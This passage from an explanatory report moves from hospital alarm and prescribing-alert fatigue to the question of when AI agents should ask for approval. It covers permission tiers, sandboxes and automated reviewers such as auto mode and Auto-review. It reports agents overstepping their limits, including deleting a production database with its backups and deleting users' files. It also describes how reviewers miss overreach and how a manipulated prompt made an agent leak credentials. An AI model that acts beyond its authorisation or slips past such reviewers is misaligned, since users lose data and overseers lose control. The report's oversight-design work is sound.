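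The unit also had no comparison group, and Paine and colleagues did not include the project among the four studies with a lower risk of bias. To qualify, a study had to account for the number of patients, test its results statistically, check that staff had carried out the changes, and measure safety. The fall in alarms is too large to be explained by chance or a few quiet weeks, so these weaknesses mainly cast doubt on the claim that patients were just as safe.

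### Can software help nurses choose better limits?

Nurses often leave the default limits in place, so Philips developed software that suggests when to change them. Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues tested it in a 56-bed intensive care unit, in a study that Philips took part in (*Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, 2018). When a nurse silenced an alarm at the bedside, a window appeared if someone had already silenced the same alarm repeatedly or if the patient had spent more than 20% of the past half hour outside the limit. The nurse could then change the limit or close the window.

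| Alarm type | Before, per bed per hour | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 1.00 | 0.91 | 9.3% |
| Breathing rate | 1.46 | 1.29 | 11.8% |
| Arterial pressure | 5.36 | 4.51 | 15.9% |
| Oxygen | 1.10 | 1.09 | 0.3% |
| All four | 3.82 | 3.64 | 4.7% |

The arterial pressure figures cover only patients with a pressure line in an artery. Overall, each bed had about four fewer of these alarms a day. The effect may have been small partly because the unit had already made the easier changes. It had lowered its oxygen limit to 88%, lengthened the oxygen delay to 15 seconds and silenced the alarms for early heartbeats.

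It is also unclear whether the software caused the reduction. Of the nurses surveyed afterward, 70% said they rarely or never saw the window. The second measurement took place in winter, when patients were sicker. Sicker patients move less, so they set off fewer false alarms, and nurses may watch their settings more closely.

Ruppel and colleagues looked for harm more directly than the Boston team did, by reviewing deaths and resuscitations for any link to alarms. They found none before or after the change. This is reassuring, but with 659 patients in the second period, they could not rule out an alarm-related event in up to about one patient in 220.

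The share of nurses who had recently seen an urgent alarm go unanswered fell from 43.9% to 25.0%. Few other results concern how staff respond to alarms rather than how much noise there is. But only 28 nurses answered both surveys, and nobody measured how fast nurses responded to alarms.

### Has newer research settled the safety question?

*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviews nine studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most were improvement projects or surveys, and none was a large randomized trial at several hospitals. The studies rarely measured patient outcomes, so the reviewers warn against concluding that the remedies made patients safer. Their search found only 38 records, including duplicates, so they may have missed some trials.

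The results on alarm counts were also mixed. On a children's unit, adjusting heart-rate and breathing limits by about 15% cut non-actionable alarms by up to 43%, apparently without compromising safety. In another study, alarms became more frequent after nurses set individual limits. This increase can happen if some patients need tighter limits than the default, and it may be an improvement. Ferreira and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found only a small overall effect on the number of alarms, which suggests that Boston's result is far from typical.

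Fewer alarms may not be enough to relieve fatigue. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes a pilot project in a transplant and heart intensive care unit that changed alarm limits, added delays and disabled some alarms. The project also set monitors to check another signal, such as the oxygen sensor's, for a pulse when the electrodes didn't detect a heartbeat, which addresses the main cause of UCSF's false asystole alarms. It concluded that the changes to default settings and standard staff training were not enough to improve alarm fatigue.

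Researchers can test proposed alarm settings without waiting years for enough deaths to compare. They apply the settings to recordings of patients who later had an emergency and check whether the alarm would still have sounded in time. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* cites analyses in which adjusting alarm delays did not compromise monitoring before cardiac arrests or urgent transfers. These tests can reveal a dangerous setting before anyone uses it, but they can't show whether nurses would respond faster if there were fewer alarms.

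### Do prescribing alerts work better in tiers?

Hospitals have tried *tiering* prescribing alerts, which means sorting them by severity and handling each class differently. Older software at Brigham and Women's Hospital, for example, blocked doctors from ordering the most dangerous drug pairs together (a *hard stop*) and showed the mildest warnings as messages that did not interrupt.

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two teaching hospitals that used the same drug interaction database. One tiered its alerts by severity, and the other showed them all in the same way. Over a year, prescribers accepted 29% of 31,876 alerts at the tiered hospital and 10% of 39,474 at the other.

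For the most severe alerts, the acceptance rate was 100% at the tiered hospital and 34% at the other. This is the least informative comparison, because the tiered hospital used hard stops for these alerts. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates* reports that prescribers at the other hospital could override them. The 100% therefore shows that the software blocked the orders, not that doctors read the alerts more carefully.

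The moderately severe alerts are a fairer test, since prescribers at both hospitals could override them. Prescribers accepted 29% of these alerts at the tiered hospital and 10% at the other. Those at the tiered hospital may have paid more attention because fewer alerts interrupted them, or because they had come to associate interruptions with serious problems. But the gap could also reflect differences in the hospitals' doctors, patients and ordering software, since tiering wasn't randomly assigned.

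Even without tiers, prescribers accepted severe alerts more than three times as often as alerts in general, so they were clearly reading at least some of them. Tiering may help mostly by showing doctors how severe an alert is, which they otherwise have to work out from the text.

In an analysis of 50,788 drug interaction alerts, clinicians were more likely to accept alerts that stood out through features such as color and shape (odds ratio 4.75). Severity had a weaker association with acceptance (odds ratio 1.74). Visibility may not have caused the higher acceptance, because hospitals that make their alerts more visible may also choose them more carefully.

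### Why not switch off the alerts that everyone overrides?

One apparently easy way to reduce alerts is to remove those that doctors nearly always override. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) tested this idea at Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam in *Turning off frequently overridden drug alerts*. They selected 24 drug interaction alerts that accounted for 72% of the overridden interaction alerts in one month, and asked 18 doctors and six pharmacists whether each could safely be turned off throughout the hospital.

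No alert got unanimous approval for removal. Thirteen of the 24 people would have removed a warning about combining insulin with certain beta-blockers (drugs that slow the heart), more than for any other alert. Six of the doctors did not want to switch off any alert, although doctors' complaints about too many alerts were one reason for the study.

The disagreements often had good causes. One alert warned against giving potassium together with a diuretic that makes the body retain it, which can raise potassium to a dangerous level. All six pharmacists and four of the six internists would have removed the alert, but none of the surgeons would have. Internists and cardiologists routinely measure their patients' potassium, so they would usually notice a problem, while the surgeons admitted that they did not measure it regularly. The alert was therefore redundant on one ward and useful on another,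 but the software could only switch it off for the whole hospital.

Some of the arguments for removing alerts were weaker. Respondents said 33 times that an alert needed no action, although the national drug database classed all 24 alerts as requiring action. Others said that only specialists prescribed the combination, or that doctors already knew about the danger. But a doctor who knows about an interaction can still forget it when busy or interrupted, and an alert can be a useful reminder.

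Letting each specialty choose which alerts to remove would solve only part of the problem. The internists agreed on four to remove for themselves, which would have cut their overridden alerts by an average of 19%. A hospital can often gain more by refining an alert than by deleting it. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* proposed refining 14 alerts and removing four, and estimated that these changes would eliminate 32% of one hospital's irrelevant alerts.

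### Can software filter out the irrelevant alerts?

Hospitals can use facts about a patient to decide which alerts to show. One hospital began using the patient's latest test result to set the severity of alerts about drugs that raise potassium. The number of alerts fell from 1,461 to 89, and the share that clinicians accepted rose from 24.4% to 87.6%.

However, the acceptance rate can rise even when useful alerts are lost. If those percentages apply to those counts, clinicians accepted about 356 alerts before the change and only 78 after it. The other 278 or so may have led to needless changes to good prescriptions, in which case the filter reduced both alerts and needless changes. But some may have protected patients whose potassium was normal at the time and rose later. The acceptance rate doesn't show how many of the lost alerts were useful.

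Machine learning can combine many more facts. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* reviewed 69 publications on software for intensive care alarms. Most aimed to remove technically false alarms. The reviewers found strong evidence that such software can help, but called for more work on alarms that are true but need no response.

In *The potential for leveraging machine learning to filter medication alerts*, Liu, Kawamoto and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict which prescribing alerts clinicians would ignore, using about 3.5 million alerts from the University of Utah's hospitals and clinics. When required to keep 99% of the alerts that clinicians had acted on, the best model could hide 54% of all alerts. Clinicians had acted on about 19% of the alerts it kept. At these rates, the filter would hide about 1.9 million of the 3.5 million alerts,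 including roughly 3,100 that clinicians had acted on.

That count of misses is probably too low, because the filter learned from what clinicians did, not from what was right for the patient. If clinicians wrongly override alerts about a dangerous interaction most of the time, the model learns to hide those alerts, and each wrongly overridden alert it hides counts as a success. A safer filter would learn from expert reviews or patient outcomes, but those are far slower and more expensive to collect than records of clicks. The Utah study also used past data, so it did not test how clinicians would treat the remaining alerts.

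### When does a stronger alert do harm?

Hospitals can also make an alert harder to override. This had limited success at the Japanese hospital that required a pharmacist's password, even though doctors heard the pharmacist's detailed reasons against the drug combination before they could continue (*Drug Interaction Alerts Overload?*). The researchers suggested temporarily turning off repeat alerts when a doctor had already overridden one for the same drug pair and patient.

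A near-complete block has a much larger effect on prescribing. Strom and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to usual practice or a "nearly hard stop" on prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in the 39-fold overdose at UCSF. The antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect, which can cause serious bleeding. Clinicians who faced the block did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of alerts, compared with 13.5% under usual practice.

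The trial ended early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients, two of whom had to wait for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The group with the block had 194 alerts, so about one in 50 led to a known delay. The block was very effective at changing prescribing. But to weigh the delays against the benefit, the researchers needed to know how many serious bleeds it prevented, and a trial with so few alerts could hardly measure that.

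The result also makes the 100% acceptance at Paterno's tiered hospital harder to interpret, because Paterno and colleagues measured whether prescribers complied, not whether any patient went without a needed drug. Complete compliance is good only if every blocked order was wrong, which is nearly certain for a 39-fold overdose but much less so for two drugs that some patients need at the same time. Doctors therefore need a quick way to get an exception when such a pair is blocked.

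## Which actions should an AI agent ask about?

Refineries and chemical plants have an established method, called *alarm rationalization*, for deciding which conditions should trigger an alarm. They need it because a control room can produce alarms faster than staff can deal with them. At the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion and fires of 1994, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE.

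The method comes from a British guide, EEMUA 191, and an American standard, ISA-18.2. Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization* quotes the standard's definition of an alarm, which covers only conditions "requiring a timely response". A team reviews the plant's alarms one by one. Processing Magazine's *From alarm floods to actionable alerts* lists what the team should record for each: the condition, the required response, the time available, and what happens if the operator does nothing. If the team can't name a response, the signal should not be an alarm, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, written by a former inspector.

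The team also ranks the alarms that remain. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) gives targets of about 80% low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. An operator should get about one alarm every ten minutes on average, because it takes roughly that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant recover. Keeping high-priority alarms rare is difficult. In a student thesis, Hills found that one company assigned high priority five to six times as often as the standards allow.

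The international standard for medical alarms, IEC 60601-1-8, also has three priorities. It does not assign a priority to any particular condition. Manufacturers do that, mainly by how severe the harm would be and how quickly it would begin, according to Har-El's *Subclause 6.1.2*, an explanation of the standard. *Design of a novel multifunction decision support/alerting system for in-patient acute care* gives the categories for speed. Harm is "immediate" if there is usually no time to correct the problem by hand, "prompt" if there usually is, and "delayed" if there is even more time. Since a 2020 amendment, one note has signaled low urgency, three notes medium and ten notes high, according to *Re-Sounding Alarms*.

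An agent's approval request also needs a defined response. A user who can't judge a script can only approve or refuse it blindly, so the request protects nobody. The action doesn't run until the user answers, so speed matters mainly after approval, when someone may or may not still be able to stop or undo the harm.

### When is a question worth the interruption?

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft email assistant that had to decide when to ask. It read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

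LookOut compared the expected value of each option. For acting without asking, this was:

(chance the user wants it × value of a wanted action) + (chance the user doesn't × value of an unwanted action)

Asking is usually slightly worse than acting if the user wants the action, and much better if the user does not. Asking therefore has the highest expected value only when the probability that the user wants the action is in a middle range. Below that range it is better to do nothing, and above it, to act. The range shifts with the situation. An unwanted action is more annoying to someone concentrating on something else, so the agent should be surer before it acts.

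The same reasoning gives a rule for an agent that is about to act. It needs five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the action is unwanted.
- *L* is the loss if an unwanted action runs.
- *d* is the chance that the person would catch it if asked.
- *c* is the cost of the interruption.
- *e* is the cost of the scrutiny that later prompts lose because of this one.

If the agent runs the action without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the person catches a share d of the unwanted actions, and the expected cost is p × L × (1 − d) + c + e. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

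**p × L × d > c + e**

The last term, e, reflects an argument in *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (Böhme and Grossklags, 2011). The paper treats attention as a scarce resource that many programs share, so each unnecessary prompt leaves less of it for the other programs that need the same person's attention. A factory that pollutes a river similarly harms people downstream, and economists often propose taxing such pollution. Böhme and Grossklags discuss a tax on attention for the same reason. Without one, a developer has good reason to count c, because annoyed users complain, but little reason to count e.

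Suppose one more request makes a user 0.01 percentage points less likely to catch each later danger, and the later requests guard against a combined expected loss of $5,000. Then e is 0.0001 × $5,000, or 50 cents. Of the five quantities, e is the hardest to measure. Anthropic's testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command after many requests, which suggests that e is above zero. However, Yan's participants did not refuse more overreach when they saw fewer requests.

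### How does the rule work in practice?

The three invented cases below assume that an interruption costs $1 in total (c + e) and that people catch 60% of unwanted actions. Yan's participants refused close to that share of overreach when they decided on every action.

| Action | Chance unwanted | Loss if it runs | Expected loss without asking | Prevented by asking | Left after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
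| Format code | 1% | $5 | $0.05 | $0.03 | $0.02 |
| Delete a shared branch | 2% | $2,000 | $40 | $24 | $16 |
| Change a production database | 5% | $100,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 |

Asking about the formatting would cost $1 and save three cents, so the agent should run it without asking. Asking about the branch saves $24 and is clearly worthwhile. Asking about the database saves far more but still leaves an expected loss of $2,000 each time, so a prompt is worth having there but is not enough protection.

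Nobody knows these quantities precisely, but rough estimates are enough to make the decisions. With these assumptions, asking saves more than it costs whenever p × L is more than $1.67. The agent should ask about the branch even if the chance that the user doesn't want it deleted is a twentieth of the table's figure. The answer also stays the same if people catch only 13.6% of unwanted actions, the share of Anthropic's testers who refused the planted command. Asking about the branch would then prevent $5.44 of expected loss. Asking about the database would prevent $680 and leave $4,320, which strengthens the case for other protection.

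For the database, the agent should also consider refusing to make the change. If the user would always approve a wanted change, asking is better than refusing only when a wanted change is worth more than about $2,100. A less valuable change should wait until someone has reduced the risk, for example by testing it on a copy.

Some actions should not depend on this arithmetic. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's approach to agents built on language models, but argues that no benefit, however large, should make up for missing authorization. An agent that doesn't know whether it has permission to do something outside its own system may ask but may not go ahead. A user's colleague would presumably object to an agent reading her private messages even if the expected loss were less than $1.67.

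### From a rule to tiers

An agent can't reliably estimate five quantities before every command, and even if it could, a user couldn't predict what it would do. Sorting actions into tiers in advance is more practical, using the rule to set the boundaries between them.

| Tier | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Little can go wrong | Formatting code |
| Run with undo | Harm is possible but easy to reverse | Moving old files to a trash folder |
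| Send to review | The action needs checking, but the user has no special knowledge of it | Installing an unfamiliar software package |
| Ask | The loss could be serious, and the answer depends on something the user knows | Deleting a shared branch |
| Refuse | Too much risk would remain after asking, or the user has no right to approve it | Deleting a production database that has no backup |

The reviewer in the third tier can be a security specialist or a second AI model. This leaves the user's attention free for other requests, so e is close to zero. But a reviewer can't always tell what the user intended. If a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", only the user knows whether that includes the ones on the shared server.

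OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent released in January 2025, was an early product with tiers like these. It browsed freely but asked before placing an order or sending an email. It handed control to the user for passwords and payment details, and required the user to watch while it worked on especially sensitive sites such as email. It declined some tasks, including bank transactions.

OpenAI later replaced Operator with an agent mode in ChatGPT. When Michael and Roesner tested that mode for *How Agents Ask for Permission*, they found no way for users to set permissions for its browser. The browser could open Gmail, for instance, which needed permission in ordinary chat. Tiers that the company sets for everyone are simple to use, but they can't account for one person's inbox being far more sensitive than another's.

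### What should decide the tier?

Reversibility matters most, because it can change L by a factor of a hundred. Suppose the server keeps deleted branches for 30 days and restoring one costs $20 of someone's time. If somebody always notices the mistake in time, asking would save only 24 cents, so the agent should delete the branch without asking. But if nobody notices in time, the full $2,000 is lost. Under the earlier assumptions, deleting without asking is the better choice only if people notice at least about 97% of wrongly deleted branches in time.

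The means of undoing an action also has to be beyond the agent's control. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database and all its backups in a single call.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends approval for every irreversible action. This might not produce many requests, since Anthropic's estimate suggests that very few actions are irreversible. But the advice is too strict for some actions and too lax for others. Sending an email is irreversible, but a user who has just dictated the text and named the recipient gains little from confirming it. The guide also counts reading a file as reversible and says such actions generally don't need approval. But if the file contains a password and the agent then sends it to an outside service, the leak can't be undone.

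Sensitive data therefore needs its own criterion, based on where the data could go as well as whether the agent may read it. An agent also has reason to ask when its action affects other people. If it deletes a colleague's work, the colleague bears the loss, but the user answers the request and may not know what the colleague needs. L should include everyone's losses, and the colleague may be the best person to ask.

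How well the action fits the request mostly affects p. If the user wrote "delete the branch called old-login from the server", the chance that this deletion is unwanted might be one in 2,000. Asking would then save only 60 cents, so the agent should go ahead. If the user wrote "clean up old branches", the agent should ask before running the same command. A fixed list of dangerous commands can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't take the user's request into account.

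When an agent is unsure, it can often do something smaller instead of asking. LookOut showed the user the right week of the calendar if it couldn't work out the exact day of a meeting. An agent can save an email as a draft instead of sending it, or rename a file instead of deleting it. When the user's goal is uncertain, Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly.

### Should people approve the plan, each step or a set of limits?

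Approving a plan takes one decision, made before the agent has done any work. This is a good way to catch a misunderstanding of the task, and Claude Code users reject far more plans than single actions. But a plan can't include what the agent discovers or changes along the way, which is how Grigorev came to approve a command that applied to his production database.

Approving each step catches problems the plan could not show, but takes far more attention. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, looked for a compromise. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks. When the result was wrong, people usually checked the steps from the start until they found the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from there. Seven of the eight were dissatisfied with checking only at the end. One also said they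 would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

The researchers turned this pattern into a model that calculates when an agent should pause for a check. For each possible pause, the model adds the time the check takes to the expected time for finding a mistake, correcting it and redoing the work. It then works backward from the end of the task to find the schedule with the lowest total. Suppose a shopping agent takes 20 seconds for each of eight items and gets the second one wrong. If the user checks only at the end, the agent spends 140 seconds redoing seven items. If the user also checks after the fourth item, the agent spends only 60 seconds redoing three. The extra check is worthwhile if it takes less time than it is expected to save.

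Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people and a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the scheduled checks and 265 seconds with one check at the end, a saving of 13.5%. The saving was about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When the mistake came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% longer. Of the participants, 39 preferred the scheduled checks.

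The average saving is probably an overestimate, even for the agents the model assumes. Every task in the comparison contained a mistake, but at the assumed error rates, about a third of tasks would have none. In those tasks, every extra check wastes time. More reliable agents would need even fewer checks.

The model also measures only time and assumes that the agent can redo whatever it gets wrong. That assumption is reasonable for an unpaid shopping cart, but not for a deletion or a payment, where a check afterward comes too late. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions add mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems to be. A product could schedule checks to avoid wasted work and also always ask before the few actions that could do serious damage.

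Participants were not very reliable judges of when to check. Many considered shopping trivial and expected few checks, but the agent often failed at it.

### Can one approval cover many safe actions?

A *bounded permission* lets the agent repeat similar actions within stated limits without asking. It differs from the "always allow" button in many products, which often covers everything a tool can do. A user who clicks "always allow" for a file search in one project folder may also be letting the agent search the whole home directory.

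Li and colleagues built a system called ConLeash that sets narrower limits. It works with the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. ConLeash describes each action by four properties:

1. where the data comes from
2. where it goes
3. whether it is sensitive
4. what the action does, such as read, write, delete or run code

An action runs without a question only if an earlier permission covers it on all four. A user who has let the agent search `/project/sales/` won't see another request for a search there, but ConLeash will ask if the agent tries to search `/home/` or delete a file in the sales folder. Each request offers several scopes, such as one file or the whole folder, and the user's choice becomes a new permission.

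Users can also state absolute rules in ordinary language, such as "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients". ConLeash blocks any action it identifies as breaking such a rule, even if another permission would allow it. A language model translates the rules and labels the four properties, but a conventional program makes the decision, so the same labels always produce the same result.

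The researchers replayed 50 real sessions from six developers and identified 291 of the 1,435 tool actions as going beyond what the user had allowed earlier. ConLeash detected 278 of these (95.5%), "always allow" detected none, and Claude Code's automated reviewer detected six. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this reviewer is meant for a different purpose, blocking actions that are risky in themselves. The reviewer let an agent working in one project delete a folder in another, because it treats local file operations as generally safe.

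The comparison favors ConLeash because the researchers identified the 291 cases using the same definition of a boundary that ConLeash enforces. It also doesn't show how many of those actions the developers would have refused. One action in five crossed a boundary, and if most of those crossings were harmless, ConLeash would have interrupted people more than five times a session for little benefit. Under the decision rule, a boundary is useful only if actions outside it are much more likely to be unwanted, or would do much more damage, than actions inside it.

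In a separate study, 16 people completed tasks with ConLeash and with ordinary permission buttons. They chose lasting permissions for 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary buttons. ConLeash allowed 41.9% of actions without asking because an earlier permission covered them. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. These results are evidence that people will use bounded permissions, but not that they will refuse the right actions when asked about those that cross a limit. In Yan's study, participants often approved overreaching actions that their own rules had sent back to them for a decision.

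ConLeash's absolute rules avoid that problem by blocking actions without asking. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 rules that participants wrote. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it to interpret.

Permissions also need a way to end. In a process plant, an operator can *shelve* a nuisance alarm, which silences it for a limited time and then automatically reactivates it. Agents often lack an equivalent. ConLeash, for example, cannot express "allow for today". Of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. The commercial agents they tested were generally better at this, but Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, had no way to withdraw access to a folder within a session, and the access was still there when the user reopened an old session.

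Michael and Roesner also checked whether the 21 research systems required little effort from the user, had precisely defined rules, and enforced them without depending on an AI model's judgment. None fully met all three criteria. Users also need to know what a setting means. When Claude's chatbot was set to "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking and explained that it had inferred permission from the user's prompt. It is sensible to create a requested draft without asking, but a user who chose that setting would reasonably expect to be asked.

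### What happens when an action lands in the wrong tier?

With the earlier figures, letting an agent delete a shared branch without asking has a net expected cost of $23, because it avoids a $1 interruption but gives up $24 of protection. Asking needlessly about formatting costs 97 cents. One missing question therefore costs as much as about 24 needless ones, so whether to ask when in doubt also depends on how often each action occurs. If an agent formats code 1,000 times for each branch it deletes, asking about all the formatting costs $970. Being cautious about each action separately can lead to a system that asks about everything, much as the company in Hills's thesis ended up with too many high-priority alarms.

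A developer can limit this by setting a target for how many requests may reach the top tier, as process plants do with alarms. The IChemE Safety Centre also suggests testing a proposed change against the past month or year of alarms. An agent's developer could do the same with recorded sessions, to see how many questions the agent would have asked under the new tiers and which known mistakes would have gone through without a question.

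Sorting by the name of a tool or command is especially unreliable, because the same tool may both list and delete files. ConLeash sorts actions by what they do, but its language model sometimes labels similar actions differently. On a test set of 984 partly synthetic sessions, it made the right decision for 98.2% of individual steps. When sessions involved several services, 95.7% of steps were right but only 82.6% of sessions had no error. It also missed some violations because it lacked a concept the rule needed. For example, it could not enforce a rule against inviting outsiders to meetings because it could not tell outside email addresses from internal ones.

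A good track record can justify moving an action to a less strict tier, but only if the possible loss is small. Zhou and colleagues suggest updating the estimated error rate after each success or failure. For an action that could lose $100,000, however, asking is worthwhile unless the chance that the action is unwanted is below about one in 60,000. An agent would need roughly 180,000 runs without a mistake to show a rate that low with 95% confidence. Few agents will change a production database that often, so past success is not a good reason to stop asking about such changes.

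It is safer to limit the damage the agent can do in the first place. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists ten principles for managing agents. The first is *least privilege*, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. An agent that can only read the production database can't delete it, whichever tier the designer put the delete command in.

### When do harmless steps add up to a harmful one?

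An agent that decides whether to ask about each action separately can miss a loss that builds up gradually. Suppose it makes 40 purchases of $20 each, and each has a 2% chance of being unwanted. Asking about any one of them would save 24 cents on average, so the agent spends $800 without asking.

Those risks are also connected, because if the agent has misunderstood what the user wants, all 40 purchases may be wrong. One question about the whole batch would then save $9.60, well above the $1 it costs. An agent should therefore ask about the total before it starts, or stop when its spending reaches a limit the user has set. The same applies to deleting files and sending messages to strangers.

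Combinations of different actions are harder to detect, as in Hossain's invoice example. Like Hossain's monitor, ConLeash tracks what the agent makes from each file, and it marks the result as sensitive if the original was. In an example from Li and colleagues, an agent compresses a sensitive file and tries to email the archive to someone outside the company. ConLeash can then block the email because the user has a rule against sending sensitive files outside the company.

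Tracking data this way has a drawback for coding agents. ConLeash can't detect what an arbitrary program does with the data it reads, so it marks the program's output as sensitive whether or not it is. Coding agents run programs constantly, so much of what they produce could be marked sensitive. Users would then get more questions about harmless files, or their own rules would block ordinary work.

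## Can a second AI model handle routine approvals?

Many of an agent's actions need to be checked but don't require special knowledge from the user. Coding agents now handle most of these in two steps. A sandbox limits what the agent can reach, so the agent can run most commands without asking the user. An automated reviewer then decides whether to allow actions that would go outside the sandbox.

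### How many requests does a sandbox remove?

Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox built on the operating system's own controls. Inside it, the agent can read files, write in the project folder and run commands without asking, but has no network access by default. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox cut approval requests by 84%.

A sandbox that blocks network access stops an agent from sending out a password, regardless of whether the agent has made a mistake or followed hostile instructions. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude a harmful prompt, and Claude leaked login details in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so a reviewer that compares actions with the user's wishes would have had no reason to block it. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's file and network access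 could have stopped the leak.

However, a sandbox can't detect overreach inside its own boundary. An agent that may write to the project folder can also delete the user's work there. Claude Cowork, which Anthropic built for people who may not understand shell commands, has stricter limits. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folder the user has chosen. It also has a setting that lets the agent change files but not delete them.

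Some useful actions have to cross the boundary, such as downloading a software package or sending code to a shared server. Asking the user to approve each one would bring back many of the interruptions, so companies have added a second AI model to review them.

### How does Claude Code's auto mode decide?

Anthropic released its reviewer, called auto mode, on March 24, 2026, according to *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*. By November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, as the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records. It handles actions in four steps:

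1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run freely. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed.
2. Edits inside the project folder also run freely, because the user can inspect them later with version control.
3. A fast filter checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to err toward blocking.
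4. If the filter flags an action, the model considers the same information again, this time reasoning before it decides.

Auto mode ignores very broad permission rules, such as one that lets any Python program run, because they would let the riskiest commands bypass the reviewer.

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not read the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve a bad action, or the output of commands, which could contain hostile instructions, so it can lack relevant facts. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a computing job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

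When the reviewer blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent usually finds another way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of overreaches when Anthropic tested it on two sets of real actions. The first set contained 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions. The second contained 52 overreaches that employees had refused at the time or someone had flagged afterward. Auto mode missed about nine of the 52, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

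In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" wants a tidier pull request but hasn't mentioned force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that as lasting permission. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

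Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the planted dangerous commands, while its testers refused 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. But the commands were plainly dangerous, so auto mode rarely had to judge whether the user had consented.

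Anthropic has since added "hard denies", categories of action that the reviewer must block even if the user asks for them, such as sending secrets outside the company. Auto mode now also checks whether a code repository is public or private before the agent sends anything there.

### How do OpenAI's and Cursor's reviewers compare?

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. It follows the two steps more strictly than auto mode, because the reviewer considers only actions that need to leave the sandbox or would otherwise require the user's approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use.

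| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent continued in a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, all 720 reviewed actions would have interrupted someone. The figures show how much less often people had to answer approval prompts, but not whether the seven denials were right or whether any of the 713 approved actions did harm.

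Dangerous actions are rare in ordinary work, so Trębacz and colleagues measured safety with invented cases. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the overreaching actions. This rate can't be compared directly with auto mode's 83%, which was measured on real overreaches, because invented cases may be easier to catch. When auto mode was tested on invented attempts to leak data, it missed only 5.7%.

Unlike auto mode, Auto-review can read the agent's updates and the output of its commands, but not its hidden reasoning. It can approve even a high-risk action that the user has clearly authorized, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. It interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. OpenAI has since released a new version, so the April figures may no longer apply. In September it announced a similar check for its always-on agents in *How we build safety, security,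 and privacy into dots* (2026).

The sandbox and Auto-review don't protect users who turn them off. In July 2026, the programmer Simon Willison quoted OpenAI's explanation of several cases in which Codex unexpectedly deleted users' files (Willison (2026)). The deletions were most common when users had given Codex full access with both the sandbox and Auto-review off.

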